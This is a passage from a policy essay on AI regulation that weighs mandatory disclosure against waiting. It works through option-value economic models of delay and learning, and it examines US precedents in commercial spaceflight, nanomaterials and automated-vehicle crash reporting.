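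A more damaging objection is that nobody may read or check what companies disclose. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* shows how badly the United States has enforced nutrition labels, Casper and colleagues' own example of a process rule. In 1994 the FDA found that 48 percent of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling.

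California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to summarise their training data, has similar weaknesses. It names no enforcement agency and sets no standard format. A developer might sensibly prefer to risk the fine, because the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation and an honest summary could help a copyright holder sue.

A disclosure law can also require the wrong information. In the UK government's hiring example, a summary of the training data would not show whether the tool discriminates, because developers can correct for skewed data during training and balanced data doesn't guarantee fair results. The regulator would need the rejection rates. Supporters of disclosure can reasonably reply that a law should name an agency, fund it and set penalties that matter to large companies, but this implies that passing a disclosure law is easier than setting up its enforcement.

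Supporters of restraint also fear that disclosure duties will grow into licensing, and the FDA's history gives that fear some support. A 1906 law let the US government inspect medicines and remove them from sale. In 1938 Congress required approval before sale, and in 1962 it also required proof that a drug works, relying on methods that officials had developed while reviewing safety. The FRONTIER Act would combine evidence requirements with powers of control from the start. A summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026) describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's activities when catastrophic risk is imminent.

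Casper and colleagues reply that if disclosure leads to stricter rules, it will be because the evidence persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This is convincing only if the evidence is balanced. Incident reports describe failures and rarely cover the times a system worked, so an agency that relies on them alone may overestimate the danger. Asking companies how often people use a system, as well as how often it fails, would reduce this bias. Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians to restrain overzealous agencies, though they admit they can't rule out abuse. Bullock (2026) adds that companies may themselves want capable regulators if the public suddenly demands action.

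### Where the positions really part

Few people on either side want to license every AI model today. The two sides disagree first about whether the important facts will become known if no law requires disclosure. Thierer expects to learn from people using AI and from the enforcement of existing law, while Casper and colleagues expect companies to withhold whatever makes them look bad. The companies' relaxed response to the Biden reporting rule doesn't settle this. If they would share the information anyway, a legal duty burdens them little but also adds little. The duty matters most when a company has something to hide, or when a previously open company gains a reason to be secretive.

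Dickinson and Frazier think agencies lack the experts to evaluate what companies would file, and they see this as a reason not to require the filings yet. Winter and Bullock largely agree about the shortage but see it as a reason to hire experts now, since officials learn to handle such information partly by receiving it.

The deepest disagreement is over whether government can still act after waiting. Rinehart's case for preserving option value depends on rules being hard to undo and on government still being able to regulate later. Winter and Bullock doubt that a government can build the capacity to act once a danger is obvious. Carpenter suspects that AI rules will be easier to reverse than drug rules for some time, because laboratories, professions and industries have not yet organised around them, although he warns against taking this for granted. If he is right, an early rule would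 use up less option value than Rinehart fears. Carpenter also points out that the most severe AI harms could be hard to recover from, in which case a government could lose options by waiting.

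## When waiting produces information: what economic models assume

Rinehart's case against passing AI bills uses the economic idea of option value. Decades ago, economists worked out when it is better to delay a decision that is hard to undo. Their results support delay only if the person who waits will know more by the end of it.

The idea took shape in environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a society choosing whether to develop or preserve a natural area. Development would be permanent, preservation would leave both options open, and the area's value was still uncertain. They concluded that society should develop the area only if the expected benefits exceeded the expected costs by some margin. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, and in a 1994 book Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck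 applied this kind of reasoning to business investments such as factories.

### Acting now or next year

Suppose a regulator is considering a rule barring employers from rejecting job applicants by software alone. Employers would spend $80 million changing their systems and couldn't recover the money if the rule proved pointless. The regulator thinks there is an even chance that the software discriminates seriously. If it does, the rule would prevent $20 million of harm this year and $180 million in later years. If it doesn't, the rule would prevent no harm. The sums below ignore interest.

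| Choice | Expected gain ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | ½ × 200 − 80 = 20 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, adopt only if the software discriminates | ½ × (180 − 80) = 50 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, adopt anyway | ½ × 180 − 80 = 10 |

A regulator that will learn the truth by waiting a year should wait, even though applicants suffer an expected $10 million of harm in the meantime. If it will learn nothing, it should act now, because a year later it would face the same even chance and would have allowed that harm for no benefit.

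The $40 million difference between the two kinds of waiting is what the information is worth to a regulator who has waited. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguished it from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In this example, the value of information is $30 million, the gain from waiting and learning ($50 million) minus the gain from acting now ($20 million). Both values are zero when no information arrives. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, made the same point about Dixit and Pindyck's version, that an option to postpone is valuable only if the decision maker learns by waiting.

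Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, corrected Fisher on one detail, pointing out that Dixit and Pindyck's measure can also include a benefit from postponement alone. If the new hiring systems were going to cost $60 million next year instead of $80 million, waiting would be worth $30 million because of the falling price, compared with $20 million from acting now. A government that had promised to learn while it waited would get that benefit without learning anything.

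Most real cases lie between full knowledge and none. Let q be the chance that the year reveals the truth, and suppose the regulator otherwise learns nothing. In this example, waiting is worth 10 + 40q, which beats acting now if q is above 25 percent. Supporters of restraint therefore need to show only that a government has a good enough chance of learning, not that it will.

### Two things that are hard to undo

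Rinehart treats the rule as the irreversible step, so waiting to regulate looks like the cautious choice. Arrow and Fisher treated development as irreversible, which was a reason to restrain the developer. The same theory can therefore support holding back AI rules or holding back AI, depending on which would be harder to reverse.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) puts both kinds of irreversibility into one model. In it, a government can adopt a pollution policy now, at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion, or wait ten years, when it will know whether each ton of lingering pollution costs society $10 or $30 a year. Waiting is better by $87 million if 2 percent of the pollution disappears naturally each year, but acting now is better by $162 million if only 1 percent does, because the damage lasts longer.

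Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in this model. When Pindyck widened the possible costs to $0 or $40 a ton, keeping the same average and the original 2 percent decay, the advantage of waiting rose to $506 million. A government that waits avoids wasting money if the damage proves small and can still act if it proves large. This is the best formal support for the common argument that uncertainty about AI is a reason to wait, but the model assumes that the government is certain to learn the truth on schedule and will be just as able to act on it then.

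Losing that power can cancel the value of the information. In the hiring example, suppose a year's growth made the software so hard to replace that a later rule would prevent only $90 million of harm instead of $180 million. Waiting and learning the whole truth would then be worth ½ × (90 − 80), or $5 million, so the regulator should act now.

It is hard to say how large option value tends to be in practice. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites only a few estimates from environmental policy. In one, for forests in Costa Rica, uncertainty justified more conservation, but this effect mattered less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth.

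### Knowledge that comes with time

In the examples so far, people learn the truth after a fixed delay. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent" learning. In "dependent" learning, only development produces the information. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but a biologist can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing. If people can learn only by developing, the case for some development is stronger.

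Two economic models of AI adoption differ on whether waiting produces information. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that learning about a new technology's risks does not depend on adopting it. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

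Let μ (mu) be the estimated probability that the technology has a disaster in store, and let λ (lambda) be the rate at which such a disaster would arrive if there is one. While nothing bad happens, the estimate changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The minus sign means that μ falls with every year that passes without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman start with μ at 20 percent and assume that a disaster, if there is one, would take 20 years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.05. One year without a disaster lowers μ only to about 19 percent, and 20 such years lower it to about 8 percent. The equation doesn't include the number of sectors using the technology. They left it out partly for simplicity, but they also argue that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses before adoption is widespread.

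Because using the technology yields no extra information in this model and may be irreversible, adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a sector has a 50 percent chance of being stuck with the technology after a disaster, and that the damage would be between one and five times the sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

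In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly if the potential damage is large. One reason is that the model makes damage proportional to the technology's capability, so a faster-growing technology would also do more harm if misused. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices less. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

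In this model, the businesses that would use the technology do the waiting, so it is not an argument for waiting by regulators. Without regulation, businesses adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would slow them with early substantive rules, either taxes or a temporary ban on the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm. A government that held back from regulating would get the fast adoption they warn against.

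### Knowledge that comes with use

The economist Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024; final version in *Economic Policy*, 2025). In his model, nobody discovers a harm until people use the technology, and more use makes discovery more likely.

The model has two periods and a "planner", an imaginary government that chooses how much AI society uses. The planner starts with an estimate, μ, of the probability that AI is harmful. The amount of use in the first period is x, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for full adoption. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out during that period with probability x. If AI is harmless, there is nothing to find. After a period without bad news, the planner's new estimate, μ̃ (mu with a tilde), is

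μ̃ = μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ)

The numerator is the probability that AI is harmful and the planner has heard nothing. The denominator adds the probability that AI is harmless, which gives the total probability of hearing nothing. Hearing nothing leaves the estimate unchanged if x is 0 and proves that AI is harmless if x is 1.

To decide how much AI to allow, the planner also needs to know what is at stake. Full use produces a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The discount factor δ (delta) says how much a benefit in the second period is worth compared with the same benefit now. Suppose first that adoption is reversible, so the planner can withdraw AI after discovering harm. The expected value of full adoption is

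b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last term is the second period's benefit, which society receives only if AI has turned out to be harmless. Full adoption is worthwhile when the total is at least zero, and rearranging gives

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 1.9/3.9, or about 0.49. The 2024 draft gives the denominator as d − δb, which would make the limit about 0.90. This must be an error, because the draft's own payoffs give d + δb and result in an expected loss of about 1.6 at a 90 percent probability of harm.

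A planner who expected to learn nothing would accept a probability of harm of at most b/d, or 1/3. The chance to learn raises that limit to 0.49. At a probability of 0.4, for example, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.54 in the second from having found out whether AI is harmful. This is the most rigorous version of Thierer's and Dickinson and Frazier's claim that people learn which problems are real by using a technology.

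The answer changes if adoption is irreversible. Full adoption is then best only when

μ ≤ b / ((1 + δ)d − δb)

which is 1/4.8, or about 0.21, with the same numbers. Between 0.21 and 0.33, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI fully, while one who expected to learn would hold some use back to avoid being stuck with a mistake. Gans also finds that a pessimistic planner, who would otherwise have allowed no AI at all, may want a little of it in order to learn.

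Gans's model fits regulatory waiting better than Acemoglu and Lensman's, because companies usually keep deploying AI while the government holds back. But the limit of 0.49 applies only to a government that can take AI out of use once it finds harm. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style commentary, Gans recommended small-scale experiments to identify harms early enough to limit the damage.

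The right assumption probably depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests can work when a product behaves in use much as it did in the test, as many medicines and building materials do. Such tests are less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond. A test could show that a chatbot writes good school essays, but not whether pupils would use it as a tutor or lose the motivation to write their own. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short summary of Gans's argument, adds misinformation and job losses to the harms that are hard to assess before deployment.

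In the UK government's hiring example, a tester could give the tool matched applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and discover much of its bias before it is sold. How far managers defer to its shortlist would become clear only once they were using it.

Even where learning about a technology's risks requires using it, limited use may be enough. Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that the first exploratory wells might reveal most of what a company needs to know. In Gans's model, by contrast, the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to use. If the first few thousand users of an AI product reveal most of its faults, society could learn nearly as much from a trial as from a full release, and the trial would be easier to reverse.

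### What silence proves

Gans's planner hears about harm as soon as anyone discovers it. Real regulators often don't, as the hiring example showed. The following extension, which is not in Gans's work, allows for this with one change to the formula. If r is the reporting rate, the share of incidents that reach the authority, the chance that the planner hears of harm falls from x to rx, so the estimate after a silent period becomes

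μ̃ = μ(1 − rx) / (μ(1 − rx) + 1 − μ)

Suppose the planner starts with an even chance that AI is harmful (μ = 0.5), and adoption is at 80 percent (x = 0.8).

| Reporting rate (r) | Chance of hearing about harm if AI is harmful (rx) | Estimated probability of harm after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.499 |

When every harm is reported to the authority, a period without reports is good evidence of safety, because a harmful technology would produce no reports only 20 percent of the time, while a harmless one would never produce any. If only one harm in ten is reported, the harmful technology would produce no reports 92 percent of the time, so the planner should barely change the estimate. The last row uses the 0.5 percent reporting rate from the earlier hiring example.

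Poor reporting also removes most of Gans's reason for adopting AI quickly. With b, d and δ as before and adoption reversible, the highest acceptable probability of harm falls from 0.49 when every harm is reported to the planner to about 0.34 when one in ten is, close to the 0.33 a planner would accept with no hope of learning. A government that wants to justify waiting to regulate by what it will learn therefore has a strong reason to improve reporting first. Evidence-gathering rules are one way to do that, and by this calculation they make it more reasonable to postpone substantive rules.

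The extension overstates the problem for common harms because it treats each period as producing a single warning that either gets through or doesn't. If each injury has an independent 10 percent chance of being reported to the regulator, 22 injuries give a 90 percent chance of at least one report. In the hiring example, five of the 1,000 wrongful rejections did reach the authority. A lack of reports is least informative when the harm is rare, or when one obstacle, such as a vendor that keeps all the records, blocks every report at once.

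A regulator will rarely know the reporting rate, r. Suppose it starts with the same even chance of harm and thinks r is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1. After a period with no reports, its estimated probability of harm should fall from 50 to about 36 percent. But the probability that r is 0.1 should rise from 50 to about 62 percent, because silence is more likely when the reporting rate is low.

### What the models leave out

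Companies have no say over reporting in either model, or in an extension with a fixed reporting rate. In practice they decide much of what a regulator hears, and they may report small faults while hiding serious ones. If 90 percent of minor faults reach the regulator but only 5 percent of serious ones do, the regulator receives a steady flow of minor reports and concludes that reporting works. Suppose it starts from an even chance of serious harm, with adoption still at 80 percent. If it applies the 90 percent rate to the absence of serious reports, it will put the probability of serious harm at 0.22, when the correct figure is 0.49.

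The policy of waiting may lower the reporting rate. A government that promises to regulate once it has evidence of harm gives companies a reason to withhold that evidence, as Casper and colleagues fear.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to this problem with a model in which developers hold different beliefs about how risky their algorithms are and the regulator can't observe those beliefs. They find that taxing developers for the harm they cause doesn't produce the best outcome under these conditions. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a supervised trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the algorithm. The trial gives the regulator evidence beyond the developer's opinion, but unlike Thierer's learning period, it requires the power to keep a product off the market.

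Some harms also take time to appear. In Gans's model, a regulator can detect a harmful technology from the first period. If a harm needs five years to develop, as a decline in pupils' writing might, the regulator learns nothing about it from four years without visible harm, and should not change an initial estimate of 0.5 for its probability. But a regulator that applied Gans's formula each year, with x at 0.8, would have lowered that estimate to below 0.2 percent after four years. Acemoglu and Lensman's equation has a similar weakness, since it makes a disaster as likely in the first year as in the twentieth.

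Other harms could arrive all at once, so that the first clear signal is the disaster itself. The planner in Gans's model can stop further damage but can't undo past damage. If d were 100 times b instead of three times, the highest acceptable probability of harm would fall from 0.49 to about 0.02, even with perfect reporting and fully reversible adoption. Learning from use is therefore sensible when harms are moderate but a poor plan for catastrophes, especially those that society wouldn't survive to learn from.

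Both models also treat AI as one technology that either is or isn't harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman let its capability grow, but in their model each year without incidents still counts as evidence about all later versions. Developers keep replacing their systems, and a new one may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't. A year without incidents is therefore better evidence about that year's systems than about later ones, and the estimate of harm should rise again when a much more capable system appears.

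In Gans's model, the planner learns only whether AI is harmful and can respond only by reducing its use. The model therefore leaves out the possibility of learning which remedies work, as the UK government hopes to do.

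## Three earlier waiting periods: spaceflight, nanomaterials and automated cars

The government can learn from a technology's use only if it hears about the harm that results. US agencies have held back from regulating three earlier technologies, and their reports describe what they heard while they waited. In commercial human spaceflight, Congress barred safety rules to protect the people on board. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked makers of nanoscale materials to volunteer what they knew. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, first asked companies to disclose information about automated driving voluntarily and later ordered them to report crashes.

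### Commercial human spaceflight

In 2004 Congress gave the Department of Transportation power to protect people aboard private spacecraft, but barred it from using most of that power for eight years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which acts for the department, could not write crew and passenger safety rules for the design or operation of spacecraft. R Street has cited this learning period as a precedent for AI.

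The bar was due to end in October 2012. Congress has extended it several times, most recently to January 1, 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). If that date holds, the learning period will have lasted 23 years instead of the planned eight.

The FAA still protects people on the ground, sets medical and training requirements for crews, and makes companies tell passengers in writing about the dangers and the vehicle's safety record. Companies and passengers must also waive legal claims against each other. These waivers prevent lawsuits from producing much of the evidence that Dickinson and Frazier expect from them.

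Congress mainly wanted spaceflight companies to learn by developing their vehicles without burdensome regulation. In 2015, eleven years into the waiting period, it also ordered a series of reports on whether the industry was ready for rules. The reports were to cover voluntary safety standards, signs of readiness and a possible safety framework. An outside organisation was to make its own assessment.

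Companies had flown 51 missions by May 2025, more than half of them since 2021. Officials writing rules in 2012 would have had very few flights to study, so the first extension is easy to defend.

Even 51 missions are weak evidence about the risk of a fatal accident. One of 36 suborbital launches ended in catastrophe, a rate of about 2.8 percent. NASA, which buys flights for its astronauts, requires designs with a calculated chance of losing the crew no higher than 1 in 270. Suppose the FAA wanted to confirm that figure from flight experience alone, with 95 percent confidence. If every flight carries the same risk, the number of consecutive safe flights it would need, n, satisfies

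(1 − 1/270)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives about 800. Companies fly several different vehicles and keep changing them, so the real number would be higher. A regulator who wants to learn sooner has to study smaller events, such as faulty parts, near misses and failed tests.

The law's main exception doesn't help with those. The FAA may regulate a design feature or operating practice that has already caused a serious or fatal injury, or contributed to an event with a high risk of one. By May 2025 only one accident had met this condition, the 2014 crash of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo on a test flight, which killed one crew member and injured another. The FAA issued no new rule, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which led the investigation, had not recommended any. All four steps of learning arguably took place, since the findings reached officials and they decided against a new rule.

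Companies have been much less open about lesser problems. The FAA's *U.S. Department of Transportation Evaluation of Commercial Human Space Flight Activities*, a September 2023 report to Congress, states that they had shown no interest in a voluntary safety reporting system. They pointed out that the law protects airlines' safety data but has no equivalent for spaceflight. They also feared that admitting a problem would cost them income or investment, and that a competitor would benefit from a lesson they had paid for. This last reason implies that companies were learning from their failures, as supporters of the bar had hoped, but were not sharing the lessons with each other.

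*Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023) is the review that Congress had ordered, carried out for the research organisation RAND. The researchers read the available literature and interviewed officials, companies and standards bodies, but the same secrecy kept them from directly assessing any company's safety practices, which companies treat as proprietary. Standards bodies had made some progress, but the people interviewed agreed that significant work remained, and the industry had not adopted a single set of standards for passenger safety. The researchers did not find that the bar had helped produce standards or readiness for regulation.

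The FAA's signs of readiness were also hard to use. Its 2017 list included why people were flying, how many companies there were, how safe the flights had been, and whether the industry had its own standards and reporting system. Many of these indicators lacked a clear definition or a way to measure them, and the FAA had set no targets. The people RAND interviewed struggled to name any threshold that would show the industry was ready. Most thought some parts of the industry might be ready for some rules before others.

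The FAA admits that its indicators had no measurable metrics. It nevertheless decided in 2019 that neither it nor the industry was ready, and in 2023 that both were. One indicator, whether the department had the authority to move to a new safety framework, was also circular, because the department would not fully have that authority until the bar ended.

Standards had a similar problem. Companies wanted them to mature before the FAA wrote rules. The FAA replied that the standards were thin partly because, without rules, nobody had set performance requirements for them to meet. It also acknowledged another reason: the few engineers with the right expertise were busy building their employers' vehicles.

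Every operator on the FAA's advisory committee for commercial space wanted to keep the bar on regulation. The committee said the industry would be ready only when flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades". A SpaceX executive warned that premature rules could slow the development of safer technology. This is a reasonable concern when three companies fly very different vehicles, since a rule that suits a capsule may make no sense for a rocket plane. That concern is a weaker argument against sharing safety data. Some companies told RAND that regulation might force them to reveal commercial secrets and make them less competitive, but the researchers found no quantifiable evidence for this.

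Ligor and colleagues advised Congress to let the bar expire and to give the FAA more resources, without recommending any particular rule. The FAA also wanted the bar to expire, and pointed out that a final rule would still take about five years. In December 2024 Congress extended the bar by three years without asking for new reports or updates to the old ones. Legislators may have found the companies more convincing, but an extension intended to produce learning would normally include some way to collect what was learned.

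The companies gained some support in April 2025 from a committee of industry representatives and other experts that the FAA had set up. The committee saw no "urgent need for a new safety framework" and argued that slow progress on standards matched the slow growth of the industry. But it agreed that the readiness indicators needed replacing.

Little had changed by November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). The bar still runs to January 2028, and the FAA has had no formal body to advise it on the industry's views since it closed its advisory committee in 2025. The government's current priority is to make launching easier. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*, a November 2026 announcement, the US Department of Transportation presented four measures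 to simplify launch and re-entry licensing. It also promised to recruit more staff for the FAA's space office, which would have to write any passenger safety rules.

### Nanoscale materials

Nanoscale materials have structures less than about 100 nanometres across, or a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. A familiar substance can have new and useful properties at that size, but those properties may also make it harmful. US law requires companies to notify the EPA before they manufacture a new chemical. But the EPA treats the nanoscale form of a known chemical as the same chemical, so a company could start selling nanoscale titanium dioxide, for example, without notifying the agency.

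The EPA tried to learn about these materials through a voluntary programme. It held a first public meeting in June 2005 and launched the programme in January 2008. In the basic part, it gave companies six months to send in what they already knew about their materials. In the in-depth part, it asked them to sponsor new tests. Officials contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the programme at more than 30 meetings.

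Sixteen companies and trade associations had submitted information by the July deadline. By December 8, 2008, 29 had done so, covering 123 materials, according to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Four companies had joined the in-depth part of the program.

To judge these numbers against what companies were selling, the EPA compared the submissions with a commercial catalogue of nanomaterials and an inventory of consumer products kept by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. It identified 91 known chemicals that companies probably sold in nanoscale form. The submissions covered 28 of these, and for 13 of the 28 they described only research and development. The gap was wider for individual materials, since one chemical can come in many nanoscale forms. The EPA concluded that companies had not reported about 90 percent of the materials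 likely to be on the market.

That percentage is rough because the catalogue didn't separate commercial products from research supplies, and the EPA included foreign suppliers whose materials might be imported. The EPA also had to decide how many listed forms of a chemical would count as evidence of commercial sale, and chose five. But the estimate would have to be very wrong for the programme to have covered most of the market.

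The submissions were also weakest on safety. Most described a material's physical properties, its uses and the company's precautions, but very few included studies of its toxicity or what happened to it in the environment. The EPA reported that no submission had so far given it reason to act against an unreasonable risk. This is not very reassuring when so few companies took part and most sent no toxicity studies.

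The programme therefore failed at detection as well as reporting. If a nanoscale ingredient in a cosmetic slowly damaged people's health, users and doctors would be unlikely to connect the two without tests, and most companies had not offered to do any.

The EPA still judged that the programme "can be considered successful". It had learned much more about which materials companies were making and how they handled them. It had also discovered several companies that needed to file notices about carbon nanotubes and similar substances, which count as new chemicals. In 2005 an advisory committee had suggested judging the programme by the rate of participation and the quality of the information, among other things, but the EPA's report gives no target for either. Without a target, the agency could call the programme a success while saying it still needed a higher rate of participation.

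The government never received most of the evidence about safety, but it did learn something important about the companies. It wrote that the poor response to the in-depth part suggested most of them were "not inclined to voluntarily test" their materials, and said it would therefore consider using its legal powers to require reports and tests.

The EPA might have learned this more quickly from the UK, whose environment department had opened a similar scheme in September 2006. By late 2008 that scheme had received 11 submissions, nine from industry and two from academics. The EPA concluded from other countries' experience that voluntary schemes needed confidentiality, outreach and deadlines. It used all of these and attracted more submissions, but most companies still did not take part. Canada was already preparing a compulsory survey.

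Governments took years to make reporting compulsory. Since 2013, France has required companies to declare every year the nanomaterials they make, import or distribute, including quantities and uses. The EPA issued a reporting rule in January 2017, eight years after its interim report. The rule requires a one-time report on each material covered, including production volume, exposure and existing safety data. This gave the EPA a legal right to information that most companies had not volunteered. But the rule doesn't require new tests, so if nobody has studied whether a material is toxic, the EPA will learn only that no study exists.

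### Automated cars

NHTSA's case involves two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving under certain conditions, as in a driverless taxi. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must stay alert throughout.

In September 2017 NHTSA issued guidance instead of rules for automated driving systems. It invited developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments explaining how they handled matters such as cybersecurity and protecting people in a crash. By September 2018 three companies had done so. A self-assessment could help a regulator understand how a company thought about safety, but it was not a record of crashes.

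NHTSA already had a compulsory reporting system for the car industry, but it was poorly suited to automated cars. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), manufacturers sent in reports only every three months and had to report a death only if somebody had alleged a defect. Small manufacturers did not have to report injuries, and companies that only operated automated vehicles generally had to report nothing. The reports also did not identify which cars had automated systems, so NHTSA could receive a report of a fatal crash without learning that software had been driving.

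In June 2021 NHTSA ordered a list of manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which a driver assistance or automated driving system had been in use during the 30 seconds before impact. By May 2022 they had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving systems. The order only gathers evidence, and NHTSA needed no new law for it because it already had the power to order any person to file reports.

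Under NHTSA's broad definitions, a company has to report a crash it hears of from any source, including a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, even before it has verified the facts. This makes it harder to avoid reporting by not investigating.

However, a company can't report a crash it never hears about. Automated driving systems usually record a lot of data, and companies tend to learn of their crashes quickly. Most cars with driver assistance, by contrast, belong to private owners, and some can't send crash data to the manufacturer, which may then learn of a crash only if the owner reports it and mentions that the system was on. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a web page that accompanies the data, a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes than one that relies on customers. Ranking manufacturers by the number of reports could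 therefore penalise the one that detects crashes best.

The order also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one company has 100 crashes over 100 million miles and another has 20 over 4 million. The second company's crash rate is five times as high, but NHTSA's data would show only that it had a fifth as many crashes.

This makes trends just as hard to interpret. NHTSA now expects about 5,400 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems each year, more than 40 times the 130 it had received by May 2022. Having more driverless cars on the road could increase the number of reports even if each car had become safer. Without mileage, the reports don't show how much of the increase comes from the additional cars.

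In 2025 NHTSA loosened the order to reduce paperwork. The new version took effect on June 16.

| Requirement | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with a death or hospital treatment | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days, update if certain facts change |
| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Always report | Report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something |
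| Month with nothing to report | Confirm this to NHTSA | No report |
| Crash involving several reporting companies | Each one reports | Usually only one reports |

NHTSA probably lost little information from most of these changes. The agency often took several days to follow up a one-day report anyway, and duplicate reports sometimes confused its staff. The end of the monthly confirmations is a greater loss. When a company reports no crashes, it no longer confirms in writing that it knows of no reportable ones, so NHTSA has no statement to check later.

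The order is cheap for the industry. NHTSA estimates that complying with the current version takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, and costs about $2.4 million in labour, an average of about $22,000 for each of the 110 companies it expects the order to cover. Compliance cost is therefore a weak argument against this order, though it may be a good one against some other evidence-gathering rules.

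The reports have also affected decisions. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, NHTSA wrote that reports on driver assistance had informed "numerous" investigations, and that it had used its experience of reading thousands of reports to decide which kinds of crash to keep asking about. NHTSA was defending its own programme, but the reports at least went to an agency that can open an investigation or press for a recall.

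The programme came close to ending before its fourth anniversary. Reuters had reported that one of Donald Trump's transition teams wanted to abolish it. The new administration kept it, but Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* argues that the 2025 changes did not do enough about companies that underreport crashes. In May 2026 NHTSA sought approval to continue the order in its current form for three more years. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reports that the agency also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which may require companies to report fleet sizes and miles travelled.

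NHTSA is now also working on substantive rules. It wants to define the driving skills an automated vehicle must have and the tests that would measure them, and to finish before Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It is also removing older requirements that assume a human driver, such as the one for a manual brake pedal.

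Some of the incidents behind this effort show what crash reports leave out. Vehicles from Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, drove through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head also complained of a "clear pattern" of automated cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles. A car can do any of these things without hitting anything, and the order covers only crashes. In the May notice, NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra burden on companies. It relies instead on complaints and news reports, which are more likely to reveal a robotaxi blocking a fire engine in public than a mistake recorded only by the car's own sensors.

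### How far the cases can be compared

The difference between three self-assessments and 522 crash reports doesn't measure how much more NHTSA learned through compulsion. The self-assessments described how companies designed and tested their vehicles, while the crash reports describe what went wrong on the road. One good self-assessment might tell a regulator more about a vehicle's design than dozens of crash reports would. The schemes also ran several years apart, and automated systems became more common in between, so NHTSA might have received plenty of reports in 2021 even if it had only asked companies to volunteer them.

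The evidence on that last point is mixed. NHTSA says that most companies now contact it directly after a noteworthy crash, before the formal report is due. That looks like willing cooperation, though the companies know they will have to report the crash within days anyway. NHTSA also says that before the order, timely notice of crashes had been "limited and generally inconsistent across manufacturers". Comparing crash notices before and after the order is fairer than the comparison with the self-assessments because it concerns the same kind of information, but it relies on the agency's judgment of its own reform.

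The EPA's experience allows a closer comparison, because the agency received compulsory notices about nanoscale materials while it was running the voluntary programme. Companies had to notify the agency before selling carbon nanotubes or other new chemicals. It had reviewed more than 50 such notices for nanoscale materials since January 2005, while companies voluntarily described 123 materials in less than a year. The voluntary programme did well if judged only by the number of materials.

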